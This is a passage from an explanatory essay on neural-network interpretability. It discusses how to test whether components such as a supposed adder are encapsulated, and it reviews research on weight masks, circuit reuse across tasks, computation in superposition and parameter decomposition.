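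The explanation of persistent answers has the same gap. If removing some units from a vision-language model eliminates the illusion answer without changing other answers, those units help produce the illusion answer. But removing them doesn't show whether a warning can affect them, which is the subject of premise 3 of the original argument.

Han's experiment contains a partial test. Interfering with neurons from other domains, which are outside the language neurons, lowered accuracy on language tasks by only 0.4 points. The corresponding losses were 4.2 points for physical reasoning and 3.7 points for social reasoning. But the experiment changed only a tiny share of the outside neurons and recorded only whether the final answer was right. A language component's result could have changed considerably without changing which of two words the model preferred.

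### A test inside the network

A direct test would measure the component's result while something outside the component changes. Take the supposed adder again. The investigator first has to find its result in the activations, for example as a direction whose value rises with the sum, and to state which activations count as the adder's input. The test then has four steps:

1. Run "17 + 25" after a neutral sentence and record the result, say 42.0.
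2. Change the adder's own input, to "17 + 35", and check that the result follows. If it moves to 52.0, the measurement works.
3. Restore the original numbers and change activations outside the adder and its input. The simplest way is to replace the neutral sentence with a contrary one, such as a claim that 17 + 25 makes 43. Patching goes further, because it can also change other units at the positions of the sum, separately or in combinations that no single sentence would produce.
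4. Check that the same changes affect something else, such as the answer to a question about what the sentence claimed.

The changes in step 3 have to come before the adder in the order of computation, because nothing in a later layer can affect it within one pass. They should also be as varied as possible, since encapsulation means that nothing outside makes a difference. A simple score for each change is

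leakage = change in the result when the outside changes / change in the result when the input changes

If the contrary sentence moves the result from 42.0 to 42.3, leakage is 0.3/10, or 3 percent. The largest leakage across all the changes matters more than the average. The clearest case of a closed component with a later stage that overrides it would be a result that stays at 42.0 while the final answer moves to 43.

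Attribution patching offers a version of this test that takes less compute. Here it estimates how strongly each outside activation affects the adder's result, rather than the gap between two answers. An estimate of zero is weak evidence of closure, because a ReLU unit that is switched off has a gradient of zero even if a large enough change would switch it on. An investigator who wants a list of important neurons can tolerate the errors that Zhang and Wang describe, but those errors are much more serious when the claim is that an influence doesn't exist.

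Patching has the opposite weakness. Activations from two runs may form a combination that the network never produces by itself, and the adder's response to it might be a poor guide to normal operation. Leakage under a natural change of context is therefore better evidence than leakage under an artificial one. The investigator should also ignore harmless changes of scale in the result, since many networks rescale their activations between layers, and a context that doubles every value hasn't altered the sum.

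A closed component must also deliver its result through a narrow channel, because the form g(h(x), z) constrains the model little if h can carry the whole input. To check this, the investigator copies only the adder's result from a run on "20 + 32" into a run on "17 + 25". The model should then answer 52, or 104 when the prompt asks for double the sum, or "yes" when it asks whether the sum exceeds 45. The investigator then does the reverse, holding the adder's result at 42 and taking everything else from the run on "20 + 32". If the answer moves towards 52, information about the numbers is reaching the output by another route. If the first test works only when the investigator copies thousands of independent directions, the channel isn't narrow.

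In 2007, the engineer Hod Lipson proposed a related criterion, that a part of a system is less modular the more its effect on the output depends on things outside it. Lange and colleagues turned this into one of their downstream measures, using second derivatives. The criterion measures whether the rest of the network uses a result in the same way everywhere, which encapsulation doesn't require. In the scaled sum, (x₁ + 2x₂)·z, the effect of the inner sum on the output depends entirely on z, so the inner sum is less modular by Lipson's criterion, even though its value never changes with z.

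None of the experiments described in this section measured leakage or exchanged a component's result in this way. The illusions would also be hard to test because the most persistent answers came from Claude models, whose weights are not public. An outside researcher would first have to find an open-weight model whose answers follow the fins as reliably as Sonnet's did.

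## Measuring what two tasks share

A set of units that matters for one task may matter for many others. This complicates premise 4 of the argument for encapsulation, which requires that an investigator can tell the component apart from the rest of the network. Most methods of finding components look for differences between tasks, so they can easily miss a component that many tasks use. Several research groups have measured how much tasks share, and their results depend heavily on what they counted.

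### Units, weights and two measures of overlap

Two tasks can share a unit without sharing any of the weights that feed it. Suppose a unit computes 2a + 3b. A task that supplies only a relies on the weight 2, and a task that supplies only b relies on the weight 3. For this reason, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, compare units to wires, which carry signals while the weights do the computing.

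Two tasks can also share weights without sharing activations if the network applies the same weights more than once. A language model uses the same matrices at every word of a text. If one prompt begins with a sum and another ends with one, the same weights can process both sums, but the activations appear at different positions. An investigator who compares activations position by position might find nothing in common. Most studies avoid this problem by treating a neuron as the same unit at every position. In a simple network that uses each weight once per input, two tasks that share a weight must also share the two units it connects.

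There are two common measures of overlap. Intersection over union (IoU), which Han and colleagues used for neurons, divides the number of weights that both tasks use by the number that at least one of them uses. Intersection over minimum (IoMin) divides the same number by the size of the smaller set. Suppose one task uses 100 weights, another uses 380, and they have 80 in common. Together they use 100 + 380 − 80 = 400 different weights, so

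IoU = 80/400 = 0.2

IoMin = 80/100 = 0.8

IoU is much lower than IoMin here partly because the two sets differ in size. Even if the larger task used every one of the smaller task's weights, IoU would be only 100/380, or 0.26, whereas IoMin would be 1. But IoMin can overstate the overlap, because a task that uses nearly the whole network will have a high IoMin with every other task.

Both measures also need a comparison with chance. In a network of 1,000 weights, two random sets of 100 and 380 weights would share 38 on average, which gives an IoU of about 0.09 and an IoMin of 0.38. In a network of a million weights, random sets of the same sizes would usually share none.

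### Training a weight mask

Attribution patching ranks neurons, but it doesn't identify which weights a task needs. Csordás and colleagues find these by training a weight mask, which records for each weight whether to keep it or set it to zero. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train the network on the whole problem, then freeze its weights.
2. Give every weight a probability of being kept, starting at 0.9.
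3. Draw a random mask from these probabilities and run the masked network on examples of one task.
4. Adjust the probabilities to reduce the errors, with a penalty for keeping weights.
5. At the end, keep the weights whose probability is above one half.

The quantity that training reduces is

loss = error on the task + α · Σ lᵢ

where lᵢ is the log-odds of keeping weight i, and α sets the strength of the penalty. A weight that the task doesn't need only adds to the penalty, so its probability drifts down. The mask can't rescale a weight, because rescaling could build a function that the network had never learned. A choice between keeping and removing has no useful gradient, so training treats the choice as a smooth one when it works out the adjustments.

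Another test is to invert the mask, so that it removes the weights it originally kept and keeps the rest. If the network can no longer perform the task, the task needed at least some of the weights the mask originally kept. If the network can still perform another task, that task doesn't need those weights.

### Two operations, and one operation twice

Csordás and colleagues used this method to test whether networks keep different functions apart and whether they reuse one function in two places. To test separation, they trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the answer. Both operations used the same input and output units, and an extra input specified the operation. The masks for addition and multiplication shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the middle layers. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition,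 as in the example of 100 and 380 above, and this size difference alone would keep IoU at or below 0.26.

A masked feedforward network, in which information passes through the layers once, tended to perform the operation that its mask had preserved even when the input specified the other one. A masked recurrent network, which applies the same weights over several steps, tended to give invalid answers to such inputs, so its two operations were probably more entangled.

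To test reuse, the team gave networks four numbers, a, b, c and d, and trained them to output a + b and c + d. The two sums had separate input and output units, so they could share weights only in between. Since both sums require the same function, a network could in principle learn one adder and use it twice. The feedforward network received one pair at a time because it couldn't have used one adder for both at once. The table gives the percentage accuracy on each sum when only some of the weights remain.

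| Weights kept | Feedforward, a + b | Feedforward, c + d | Recurrent, a + b | Recurrent, c + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask for a + b | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| All weights outside that mask | 20 | 94 | 2 | 100 |
| Mask for c + d | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| All weights outside that mask | 92 | 21 | 99 | 2 |

An accuracy of 1 percent is no better than guessing, so each network had learned two adders with almost no weights in common. The recurrent network did so even though it could have used the same weights to perform the sums one after the other. Csordás and colleagues conclude that weight sharing depends more on common inputs and outputs than on common function.

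They attribute this to the routing that reuse requires. To use one adder twice, the network has to bring both pairs of numbers to it in the same form and send the results to different places. Ordinary weights have to do this routing as well as the arithmetic, so learning a second adder may be easier.

Spare capacity probably also affects how much tasks share. In another experiment, the team trained a network on a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels scrambled in a different way. A new first layer could undo the scrambling, so the later layers could have been reused completely. The tasks shared less than 20 percent of their weights while the network had free capacity, and shared more only as it filled up. A language model has to fit far more tasks into its weights, so its tasks may be more likely to share them. Han and colleagues found that arithmetic problems in different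 formats use many of the same neurons in large models, which we would not expect from the small networks.

Duplicates also affect how we should interpret a mask. Suppose a network contains two adders, either of which is enough for a task. The penalty favours keeping only one, so two masks trained for the same task may keep different adders and have an overlap of zero. In the feedforward network, using only the weights outside the mask for a + b still gave the right answer for 20 percent of those sums, so the mask had not captured everything that could add that pair.

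Low overlap between the masks for two tasks therefore means little unless two masks for the same task overlap strongly. Csordás and colleagues tested this with image classifiers, training two masks for each of 100 pairs of image classes. The IoU between the two masks averaged 93 percent. Dropout encourages duplicates, and these networks were trained without it, so masks could be less stable in other networks.

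### A circuit that serves two tasks

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found evidence of reuse in a language model, GPT-2 Medium, by studying its attention heads. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which bring information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and an MLP block, which contains the layer's neurons.

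In one task, the model reads a sentence about Matthew and Robert and should complete "Robert gave a ring to" with "Matthew". In the other, the prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model should give the colour of the pencil. In both tasks, some attention heads detect a repeated word, such as "Robert" or "pencil", and "mover" heads copy the answer from earlier in the text. The tasks differ in the step between detecting and copying. In the names task, "inhibition" heads reduce the mover heads' attention to the repeated name, while in the colours task a different set of heads directs their attention to the right object.

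The two circuits have 32 heads between them and share 25, so their IoU is 0.78. Four heads belong only to the name circuit and three only to the colour circuit. Circuits for different tasks don't always overlap this much. A circuit that other researchers found for comparing numbers in the smaller GPT-2 shares almost nothing with the name circuit.

The inhibition heads were missing from the colour circuit, but they were active during the colour task. They spread their signal over all the colours, including the right one, so it didn't help. Replacing their activations with those from another input even improved the model's preference for the right answer by 1 to 3 percent. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to behave more as they do in the name task, accuracy on colours rose from 49.6 to 93.7 percent. The heads could evidently help with the colour task, but the prompts lacked a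 clear enough signal of what to suppress. A head can therefore be missing from a circuit even though it is active and could help with the task.

### Parts that nearly every task needs

A head shared by two tasks might perform the same step in both, or the model might need it for almost any task. Li and Subramani raise the second possibility as an objection to earlier claims of reuse. They compared six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion weights. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the name task above, a multiple-choice task about colours, and an easy and a hard set of science questions from the same benchmark.

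They ranked the parts of each model with two variants of attribution patching: EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over several points between the original and the alternative input, and RelP, which replaces the gradient with a backward signal that preserves the total contribution from layer to layer. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they took the top 10 percent of parts as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of these circuits.

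To find out whether a circuit is specific to its task, they set it to zero and calculated

specificity gap = loss on a task without its own circuit − average loss on it without another task's circuit

If removing the addition circuit lowers the addition score by 60 points, and removing the other circuits lowers it by 58 points on average, the gap is only 2 points. Li and Subramani did all this twice, once for attention heads and whole MLP blocks and once for individual neurons.

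| | Heads and blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates in each model | 234 to 1,188 | 229,376 to 350,208 |
| Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| The same share, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

The same heads and blocks recur across a task's examples, but removing them harms other tasks about as much as the task itself. Neurons are much more specific to a task, but few of them recur. Those few still matter, because an example's circuit contains more than 20,000 neurons and even 4 percent of that is roughly a thousand. The name task is an exception, since removing its recurring neurons had no effect, perhaps because it relies mainly on attention heads.

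In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six task circuits that EAP-IG found. Fourteen were whole MLP blocks, which make up only about 4 percent of the model's attention heads and MLP blocks combined. The other three were attention heads. One gave 7.9 times as much attention to the start-of-text marker as to the body of the prompt, and the other two attended to the relevant words in every task. Li and Subramani didn't examine what the 14 blocks do.

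Much of this overlap could come from counting such large parts. A block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can share a block without sharing any neurons. Counting neurons instead removed nearly all the overlap, except between the two sets of science questions. *Weight Patching* (2026) reports a similar result for six instruction-following tasks in Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion weights. The most important heads and neurons mostly differed between tasks. But the small overlap that Han and colleagues found across domains was well above chance, so the domains don't use entirely separate neurons either.

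Han's team summed each neuron's score over all the examples of a task, which doesn't show whether the same neurons mattered in each example. Li and Subramani's result suggests that they often didn't. That would make it hard to identify a component with a fixed list of neurons. An adder might use one set of neurons for 17 + 25 and a largely different set for 61 + 8, yet represent both sums along the same direction. In Gemma-2-2B, the team repeated the analysis with patterns of activity that a separate network had extracted as candidate features, and these recurred only slightly more often than neurons.

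The two ranking methods gave different rankings for heads and blocks as well as for neurons. The EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, whereas the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23. A comparison between tasks is therefore useful only if it uses the same method for both, and even then another method might give a different result.

Some parts seem to be specific to one task at the coarser level. Li and Subramani compared pairs of tasks using only heads and blocks that appeared in every example, then separately removed the parts both tasks shared and the parts exclusive to one. Removing the shared parts did the most harm on every task except addition. Removing the parts exclusive to addition reduced accuracy by 95 percent on addition and 25 percent on the other tasks, so arithmetic is a promising place to look for a component.

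### One part in different roles

Overlap measures show whether two tasks use the same part, not whether the part does the same thing in both. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, tested whether it does by keeping the facts in the prompt fixed and changing only the question. Each prompt states which of three arrows are present in a small diagram: A to B, B to C, and A to C. One question asks whether both steps of the path from A through B to C are present, and another asks whether the direct arrow from A to C is present. If the diagram has the path but no direct arrow, the answer to the first question is yes and the answer to the second is no.

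They chose three attention heads in each of five models, shifted a head's output by two units in each direction, and measured the response further on:

influence = (response to the positive shift − response to the negative shift) / 4

In Falcon-H1-1.5B, the first head's influence on the third was 0.0107 for the path question and 0.0238 for the direct-arrow question. The first head's influence on the second changed from −0.0145 to 0.001. The pattern of influence also changed with the question in the other four models.

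Mohapatra and Bassett also report that the pattern of influence changed more between questions than each part's importance for the answer did. This comparison is less convincing because, besides the heads, it included the model's overall activation state at a later layer, which dominated the importance scores. Without that state, influence changed more in two models and importance changed more in the other two.

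In a second, more revealing experiment, prompts asked Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B either whether the arrow in Fact 1 was present or whether the arrow in Fact 2 was. The team measured the average difference between the two questions in an early layer's activations, then added that difference to the activations on prompts about Fact 1. They did the reverse on prompts about Fact 2. Both models switched to the other fact's answer on all 512 prompts where the two answers differed. Random changes to the same activations altered no answers.

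The edit also made the heads respond more to Fact 2, even though the prompt still asked about Fact 1. Fact 2's share of each head's response to changes in the facts rose by 79 percentage points in Gemma's second head and by 97 in its third. The increases in Qwen were 69 and 92 points. Restoring either head to its original output undid less than 2 percent of the change in the model's preference between the answers, so neither head controlled the switch by itself.

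Whether the heads changed roles depends on how we describe the role. "Reports Fact 1" describes them correctly for only one of the questions, while "reports the fact that the question asks about" describes them correctly for both. Under the broader description, the question is part of a head's own input, so the head can't be closed to it, though it might be closed to everything else. An investigator has to choose between the descriptions before testing for leakage.

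They also studied how later parts use a head's output, since this use can vary without making the head any less encapsulated. In versions of Gemma and Qwen trained further on such diagrams, the same artificial change to the second head produced a response in the third that was 1.4 to 1.5 times as strong when the fact could affect the answer as when it couldn't. Switching from Fact 1 to Fact 2, by contrast, changes which input affects the head's own result.

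In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the task fixed and changed the style of the prompt. For example, one can ask a model for a capital city with an instruction, such as "The capital city of Japan is", or with examples that pair other countries with their capitals. They looked for heads whose output, translated into the model's vocabulary, gives words that name the task, such as "cities" for the capitals task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an average of 73 percent of these heads were common to both styles across 17 tasks.

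The criterion for such a head is lenient. In at least 10 percent of prompts, one of the ten words it most strongly indicates has to match a list of words about the task. But activation patching supports the claim that the heads do the same thing in both styles. Yang and colleagues took the heads' average activations from prompts of either style and inserted them into bare prompts such as "Japan:". Accuracy rose by similar amounts for both styles, while activations from a question about Japan's currency didn't have this effect. They also cite earlier work on another kind of task-representing head, which found mostly different heads for instructions and examples. The 73 percent figure therefore doesn't apply to everything in the model that represents a task.

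The same head can still have different outputs in different tasks. Head 25 in layer 16 indicates "cities" when the task is to name a capital and "companies" when the task is to name a product's maker. A count of shared heads would treat these as the same. A head could also give the same result under every rewording of a question but a different one when the question changes, so a test of encapsulation that checks for leakage only by rewording the prompt would miss the difference.

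### Whether a reused part is still a module

Philosophers and cognitive scientists have debated a similar problem about the brain. Michael Anderson's *Neural reuse* (2010) describes theories in which a brain circuit can keep acquiring new uses after its original function is established. The circuit need not change much, because it may only need new connections to other parts of the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two examples. A region once thought to be only for faces also helps recognise cars and birds, and Broca's area, once associated with producing speech, also helps recognise actions.

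These findings are evidence against modules that have their own dedicated brain tissue. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, who argues that the whole mind is modular, accepts this and allows modules to share parts. Another response is to reserve the word "module" for much smaller parts, each performing one narrow operation that many abilities use, such as a step in detecting edges. But activity elsewhere in the brain can change what a small part does, and if the change is large enough, no single description of the part's function fits all its uses.

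A part can be reused and still be encapsulated, as long as the surrounding task doesn't change the part's result. Carruthers's modules don't have to meet this standard, because he drops Fodor's requirement that a module use no outside information.

Sharing does make an encapsulated part harder to find, in a different way for each test. The table takes the adder as its example.

| Test | Effect of sharing | Possible wrong conclusion | Check |
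|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Removing the adder also harms bystander tasks, such as reading dates. | The damage was general, so there is no adder. | Replace its result with another sum and see whether each answer changes accordingly. |
| Contrast between probe and control inputs | If both kinds of input need addition, the adder's similar responses cancel out. | The adder's units have nothing to do with the task. | Add a control that needs no addition. |
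| Weight mask | The mask keeps one set of weights that is sufficient, and may leave out a second adder. | The set is the only one, or two tasks use different adders because their masks kept different copies. | Train several masks for each task and test the inverted masks. |
| Overlap between circuits | Every task that needs addition includes the adder, so no circuit has it to itself. | The model has no separate component for addition. | Compare tasks that need addition with a wide range of tasks that don't. |

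## Many computations in one set of weights

An adder shared by many tasks is still a definite set of units that an investigator can study once they are found. Superposition makes this harder because it spreads each computation over many units and involves each unit in several computations. In theory, a computation could still run unaffected by the others. It is less clear whether trained networks work this way, and researchers have developed two ways to separate computations that would otherwise share weights.

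### Two features in overlapping units

Suppose a network stores feature A in units 1, 2 and 3 and feature B in units 3, 4 and 5, and reads each feature by averaging its three units. If A is 6 and B is 0, the units hold 6, 6, 6, 0 and 0. A reads correctly as 6, but B reads as 2 because unit 3 counts towards both averages. This kind of error is called interference. If each feature had six units and the two shared only one, B would read as 1.

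The two features correspond to the directions (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1, 1) in activation space, which meet at an angle of about 70 degrees. Perpendicular directions don't interfere, but a layer of 1,000 units can hold only 1,000 of them. It can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in such a layer typically meet within about two degrees of a right angle, so each adds about 3 percent of its value to the reading of the other. This interference is tolerable if few features are active at once. With 100 active features, the errors partly cancel but still come to about 30 percent.

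The number of features a layer can store this way grows exponentially with its width. Computing with these features is harder because errors from each step carry over into the next.

### Many small networks inside a large one

A mathematical construction from 2024, corrected in 2025, shows how a network could compute in superposition over many layers. It builds T small networks, each with d units per layer, into one large network with D units per layer. D is smaller than T × d, so the small networks can't all have their own units. At most z of them are active on any input, and the others have activations of zero. With 1,000 units in each large layer and four in each small one, the steps are:

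1. Divide the 1,000 units into four groups of 250, one for each unit of a small network.
2. Copy each small unit onto several units in its group, for example six. Each small network then uses 24 of the 1,000 units. Choose the copies so that no two small networks share more than one unit in any group.
3. Work out the weights that each small network needs. They average the six copies of each value, apply the small network's own weights and write each result to six units in the next layer.
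4. Add these weights together for all the small networks.
5. Change the assignment of units from layer to layer, so that the same small networks don't keep interfering with each other.

In symbols, the weights of one large layer are

W = Σₜ Eₜ wₜ Uₜ

where wₜ contains the weights of small network t, Uₜ averages the copies of its values and Eₜ writes the new copies. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of small networks that fit is about

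T ≈ D² / (z²d²)

A small network has d² weights per layer, and the large one has D². With one small network active at a time, the small networks can therefore have about as many weights in total as the large network. They couldn't have many more, because the large network's weights have to encode all the small networks. In the example, the formula gives 62,500 small networks if one is active at a time and 2,500 if five are. Only 250 would fit if each had its own units.

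### How noise grows over layers

When an active small network writes to its units, it also changes some units that inactive networks use. The stray values are about √(zd/D) of the size of the signal, or 6 percent in the example with one network active. This would be harmless if inactive networks did nothing, but their weights are still part of W. In the next layer, those weights pass the stray values on, and some of them reach the active network's units. From the second layer onwards, the noise in an active network is about

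√((l − 1) · zTd² / D²)

where l is the number of the layer. With 557 small networks, one of them active, this comes to 9 percent in the second layer and 19 percent in the fifth.

The error grows this slowly only because ReLU removes most of the noise. A unit that only inactive networks use stays at zero as long as its stray input is below a threshold, so noise gets through only in units that an active network is using. Without this suppression, each layer would multiply the error by about √(Td/D), which is above 1 whenever there is superposition and about 1.5 with 557 small networks.

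The 2024 version estimated the noise correctly for one layer but not for several, and errors under its scheme would have grown out of control. The correction limited how many units any two small networks share and used ReLU to contain the noise. Capacity still depends on the number of weights, but it is now inversely proportional to the square of the number of networks active at once, rather than to the number itself.

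### A test with hand-written weights

Researchers tested the construction by setting the weights of a network by hand. They built 557 small networks into layers of 1,000 units, with six copies of every unit in each small network. Each small network rotates a pair of numbers by a fixed angle at every step, but only if its on-switch is set to 1. Two of its four units carry the pair, and the other two carry the switch.

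The researchers compared the errors with those from always guessing the average answer. With one small network active, the average network did better than guessing on the first four of five rotations, and all 557 did better on the first two. With two active, the first rotation was the only one on which every network did better than guessing. With three active, at least one network did no better than guessing on the first rotation.

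The failures began with the switches. Each ignores stray input below 0.25, but larger errors start to turn on inactive networks. Those networks add more noise, which turns on still more of them, in a chain reaction the researchers call a seizure.

The construction worked reliably only when T(d/D)² was below about 0.004. In layers of 1,000 units, that allows 250 small networks, the same number that would fit without sharing. If the same threshold held in layers of 10,000 units, 25,000 small networks would fit instead of 2,500, but nobody has tested the construction at that size. The large capacities in the theory may therefore apply only to very wide networks.

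Other constructions do better under stricter conditions. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a toy network whose layers of 21 units hold 64 small circuits. With only one circuit ever active at a time, the network computes its result without error.

### Closed computations without units of their own

Within the range where the construction works, each small network is almost perfectly encapsulated, and its result is supposed to depend only on its own input and weights. Yet it shares all its units with other small networks. In the test, each unit of the large network served about 13 small networks on average. The weights were mixed too, because the researchers stored the average of all the small networks' weights once and then added each network's differences from that average.

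Ablation could mislead an investigator about such a component. Setting its 24 units to zero would destroy it, but about 75 other small networks would also each lose one of the six copies of their values. The damage would be widespread and mostly mild, so the investigator might conclude that the units had no particular function. Removing only this component would require subtracting its term, Eₜ wₜ Uₜ, from the weights.

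Inputs that activate one small network at a time would show the encapsulation most clearly. Inputs that activate several would produce leakage, because each active network adds noise to the others. This is a problem for the leakage test on the supposed adder, which puts a contrary claim before the sum. Processing the claim activates other computations regardless of its content. If the result moves from 42.0 to 42.3, the claim's content may have influenced the adder, or the adder may just share units with whatever processes the claim.

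### Telling interference from real influence

No published experiment seems to have tried to distinguish between these two explanations in a component of this kind. The checks suggested here are inferred from the construction.

The direction of the change is probably the best clue. If claims about the answer to 17 + 25 influence the adder, a claim of 43 should raise its result and a claim of 41 should lower it. Interference depends on which units the sentence activates, so it should have no consistent relationship to the number claimed. The investigator should repeat each claim in many wordings, preferably in several languages, because similar sentences activate similar units and would interfere in similar ways. Averaging over enough wordings should largely cancel the interference and leave the real influence.

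Irrelevant text, such as a passage about gardening, provides a baseline because any change it causes in the result of the sum is probably interference. If contrary claims change the result no more than irrelevant text does, and in no particular direction, the leakage is compatible with encapsulation. Leakage from interference should also increase as more unrelated computations become active.

Another check is whether the influence is useful to the network. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies connections that exist only because a network has compressed many computations into too little space. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* looks for such connections in a trained transformer with one layer and 2.9 million weights. It rewrites the model as 331 million "virtual weights", each of which is the direct effect of one item,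 such as a word fragment, on another. The strongest direct effect of "IN" on the next fragment was to make "utions" more likely. But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, so this connection could only make the predictions worse.

The researchers measured how much each connection changes the model's output and whether removing it raises or lowers the loss (the model's average prediction error). Removing the 70 percent of connections with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01. The connections with the most effect were overwhelmingly helpful, although some harmful ones also had large effects. An investigator could apply the same measurement to a connection that carries outside influence into a component. If removing the connection makes no difference over a large body of text, or improves the predictions, the influence is more likely to be interference. This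 takes a lot of data, because a single connection usually helps in some places and hurts in others. The researchers used up to a billion word fragments for the tiny model.

### What training finds in a toy network

The hand-built networks show what is possible, but training might find something else. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a toy network on a task for which theorists had already designed a solution. The network receives 100 binary inputs, three of which are 1, and has to output whether both inputs are 1 for every pair. There are 4,950 pairs, but the network has only 1,000 hidden units.

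In the theorists' solution, each hidden unit connects to only a few inputs. The trained network connected every hidden unit to every input and used every hidden unit for every output. Each connection had one of two weights, about 0.1 or −0.25, in a random pattern. For any pair of inputs there are therefore four classes of unit. Class A has the positive weight for both inputs, class C has the negative weight for both, and the two mixed classes have one of each. If each unit also adds a constant of 0.05 and applies ReLU, and the other inputs are 0, the activations are:

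| Class of unit | Both inputs 0 | Only the first is 1 | Only the second is 1 | Both inputs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Mixed: positive for the first, negative for the second | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed: negative for the first, positive for the second | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Class C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 × (A + C − both mixed classes) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

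The last row gives the right answer in every column. Averaging over the many units in each class reduces the noise from the other 98 inputs. Newgas found that the network used this solution even when it had enough hidden units to give every pair its own.

If language models compute like this, overlap measures would be of little use, because every computation would use every unit. A component could exist only as a pattern of weights across the whole layer. Each answer would also depend slightly on all the other inputs, so no computation would be perfectly closed.

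But Newgas's toy network has only one computing layer, so the noise that limits the hand-built networks cannot accumulate. In preliminary experiments, other toy networks with one computing layer also failed to develop sparsely connected circuits. The circuits did become sparse when researchers added noise to the inputs to imitate errors from earlier layers. Deep networks might therefore resemble the hand-built networks more than Newgas's network does, though there is little evidence for this.

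### Splitting the weights into simple pieces

If computations are mixed in the weights, an investigator can try to divide the weights themselves, instead of sorting units into groups. This is the aim of parameter decomposition, which writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

Each piece measures how much of one direction, V_c, is present in the incoming activations and writes that amount along another direction, U_c. For example, if V_c = (3, 0, 1) and U_c = (1, 2), the activations (1, 5, 0) give 3 × 1 + 0 × 5 + 1 × 0 = 3, so the piece writes 3 × (1, 2) = (3, 6). A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

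The method looks for pieces such that only a few are necessary for each input. An additional network estimates how necessary each piece is on a given input with a number g_c between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies each piece by a mask value m_c between g_c and 1. A piece with g_c = 1 stays intact, and one with g_c = 0 can be weakened by any amount or removed. The output should barely change, whatever combination of unnecessary pieces is removed.

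The combinations matter because two pieces can cancel each other. If one piece adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing either one alone changes the score by 5, but removing both changes nothing. Someone who removed all the doubtful pieces together would therefore conclude that both were unnecessary.

The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, appeared in 2025 and used components as large as the original weights. Stochastic parameter decomposition, from the same year, introduced the simple pieces and random masks, which made harder toy networks manageable. Bushnaq and colleagues extended it to a language model with a version that adds masks chosen to do as much damage as possible. Their training minimises a weighted sum of five losses, where f is the network's output, W′ is the masked sum of pieces and D measures how far two sets of predictions differ:

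| Loss | Formula | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Random reconstruction | D(f(x; W), f(x; W′)) with random masks | Keep the output when unnecessary pieces are missing |
| Adversarial reconstruction | The same, with the masks that make it as large as possible | Keep the output in the worst cases too |
| Importance | Average over inputs of Σ_c g_cᵖ | Need few pieces on each input |
| Frequency | Average of Σ_c g_cᵖ · log₂(1 + total of g_cᵖ over the batch) | Need each piece on few inputs |
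| Remainder | Squared size of W − Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ | Make the pieces add up to the original weights |

The frequency loss deals with computations that a single piece could combine. In the toy network with 64 circuits, groups of eight share their starting or target units, and the eight circuits in a group add up to one simple piece. The importance loss does not favor separating them, because only one is active at a time.

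The language model had four layers and 67 million weights. The decomposition could use up to 38,912 pieces but used about 10,000. On average, 205 of these were necessary at each position in a text. The model had more neurons (12,288) than the decomposition used pieces, so there is no sign that it performed vastly more computations than it had units, although some pieces may combine several computations. Many pieces had roles that people could describe, and computations in the attention layers often spanned several heads.

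The decomposition is far from exact. The original model's loss was 2.71. With all the pieces present it was 2.72, with random masks 2.84, and with only the necessary pieces between 2.94 and 3.02. The original model would have reached a loss in that last range after about a tenth of its training. With worst-case masks, the difference from the original predictions was 0.83 when the search for damaging masks ran for 20 steps, but 25 when it ran for 160. Supposedly unnecessary pieces can therefore have large effects in some combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a good decomposition has to withstand every combination, but it is unclear how much it should withstand.

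### Decomposing only what the probe inputs use

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) describes the version closest to using probe inputs. This method looks only for pieces that matter on chosen inputs and leaves everything else in one large remainder. It also trains on ordinary text, with the remainder switched on, so that the pieces interfere as little as possible with other inputs. When Vigouroux and Sharkey left out the ordinary text, removing the resulting pieces did a lot of damage on other inputs.

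After tests on toy networks, they tried the method on two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers nearly always complete with "np" and "pd". In the same four-layer model, it found 77 pieces for the two lines together. Even these two narrow abilities had both separate and shared parts. Analysing each line separately showed that 18 of the 77 matched pieces for numpy only, 19 matched pieces for pandas only and 32 matched pieces that both lines seemed to use.

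In a larger model, with 12 layers and 85 million weights outside its vocabulary tables, removing the pieces specific to one line erased the model's completion of that line and left other predictions almost unchanged. Vigouroux and Sharkey then took two pairs of line-specific pieces and swapped the directions they write to. After the swap, the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". The training doesn't optimise for such swaps, so the result is good evidence that the pieces do what they appear to do.

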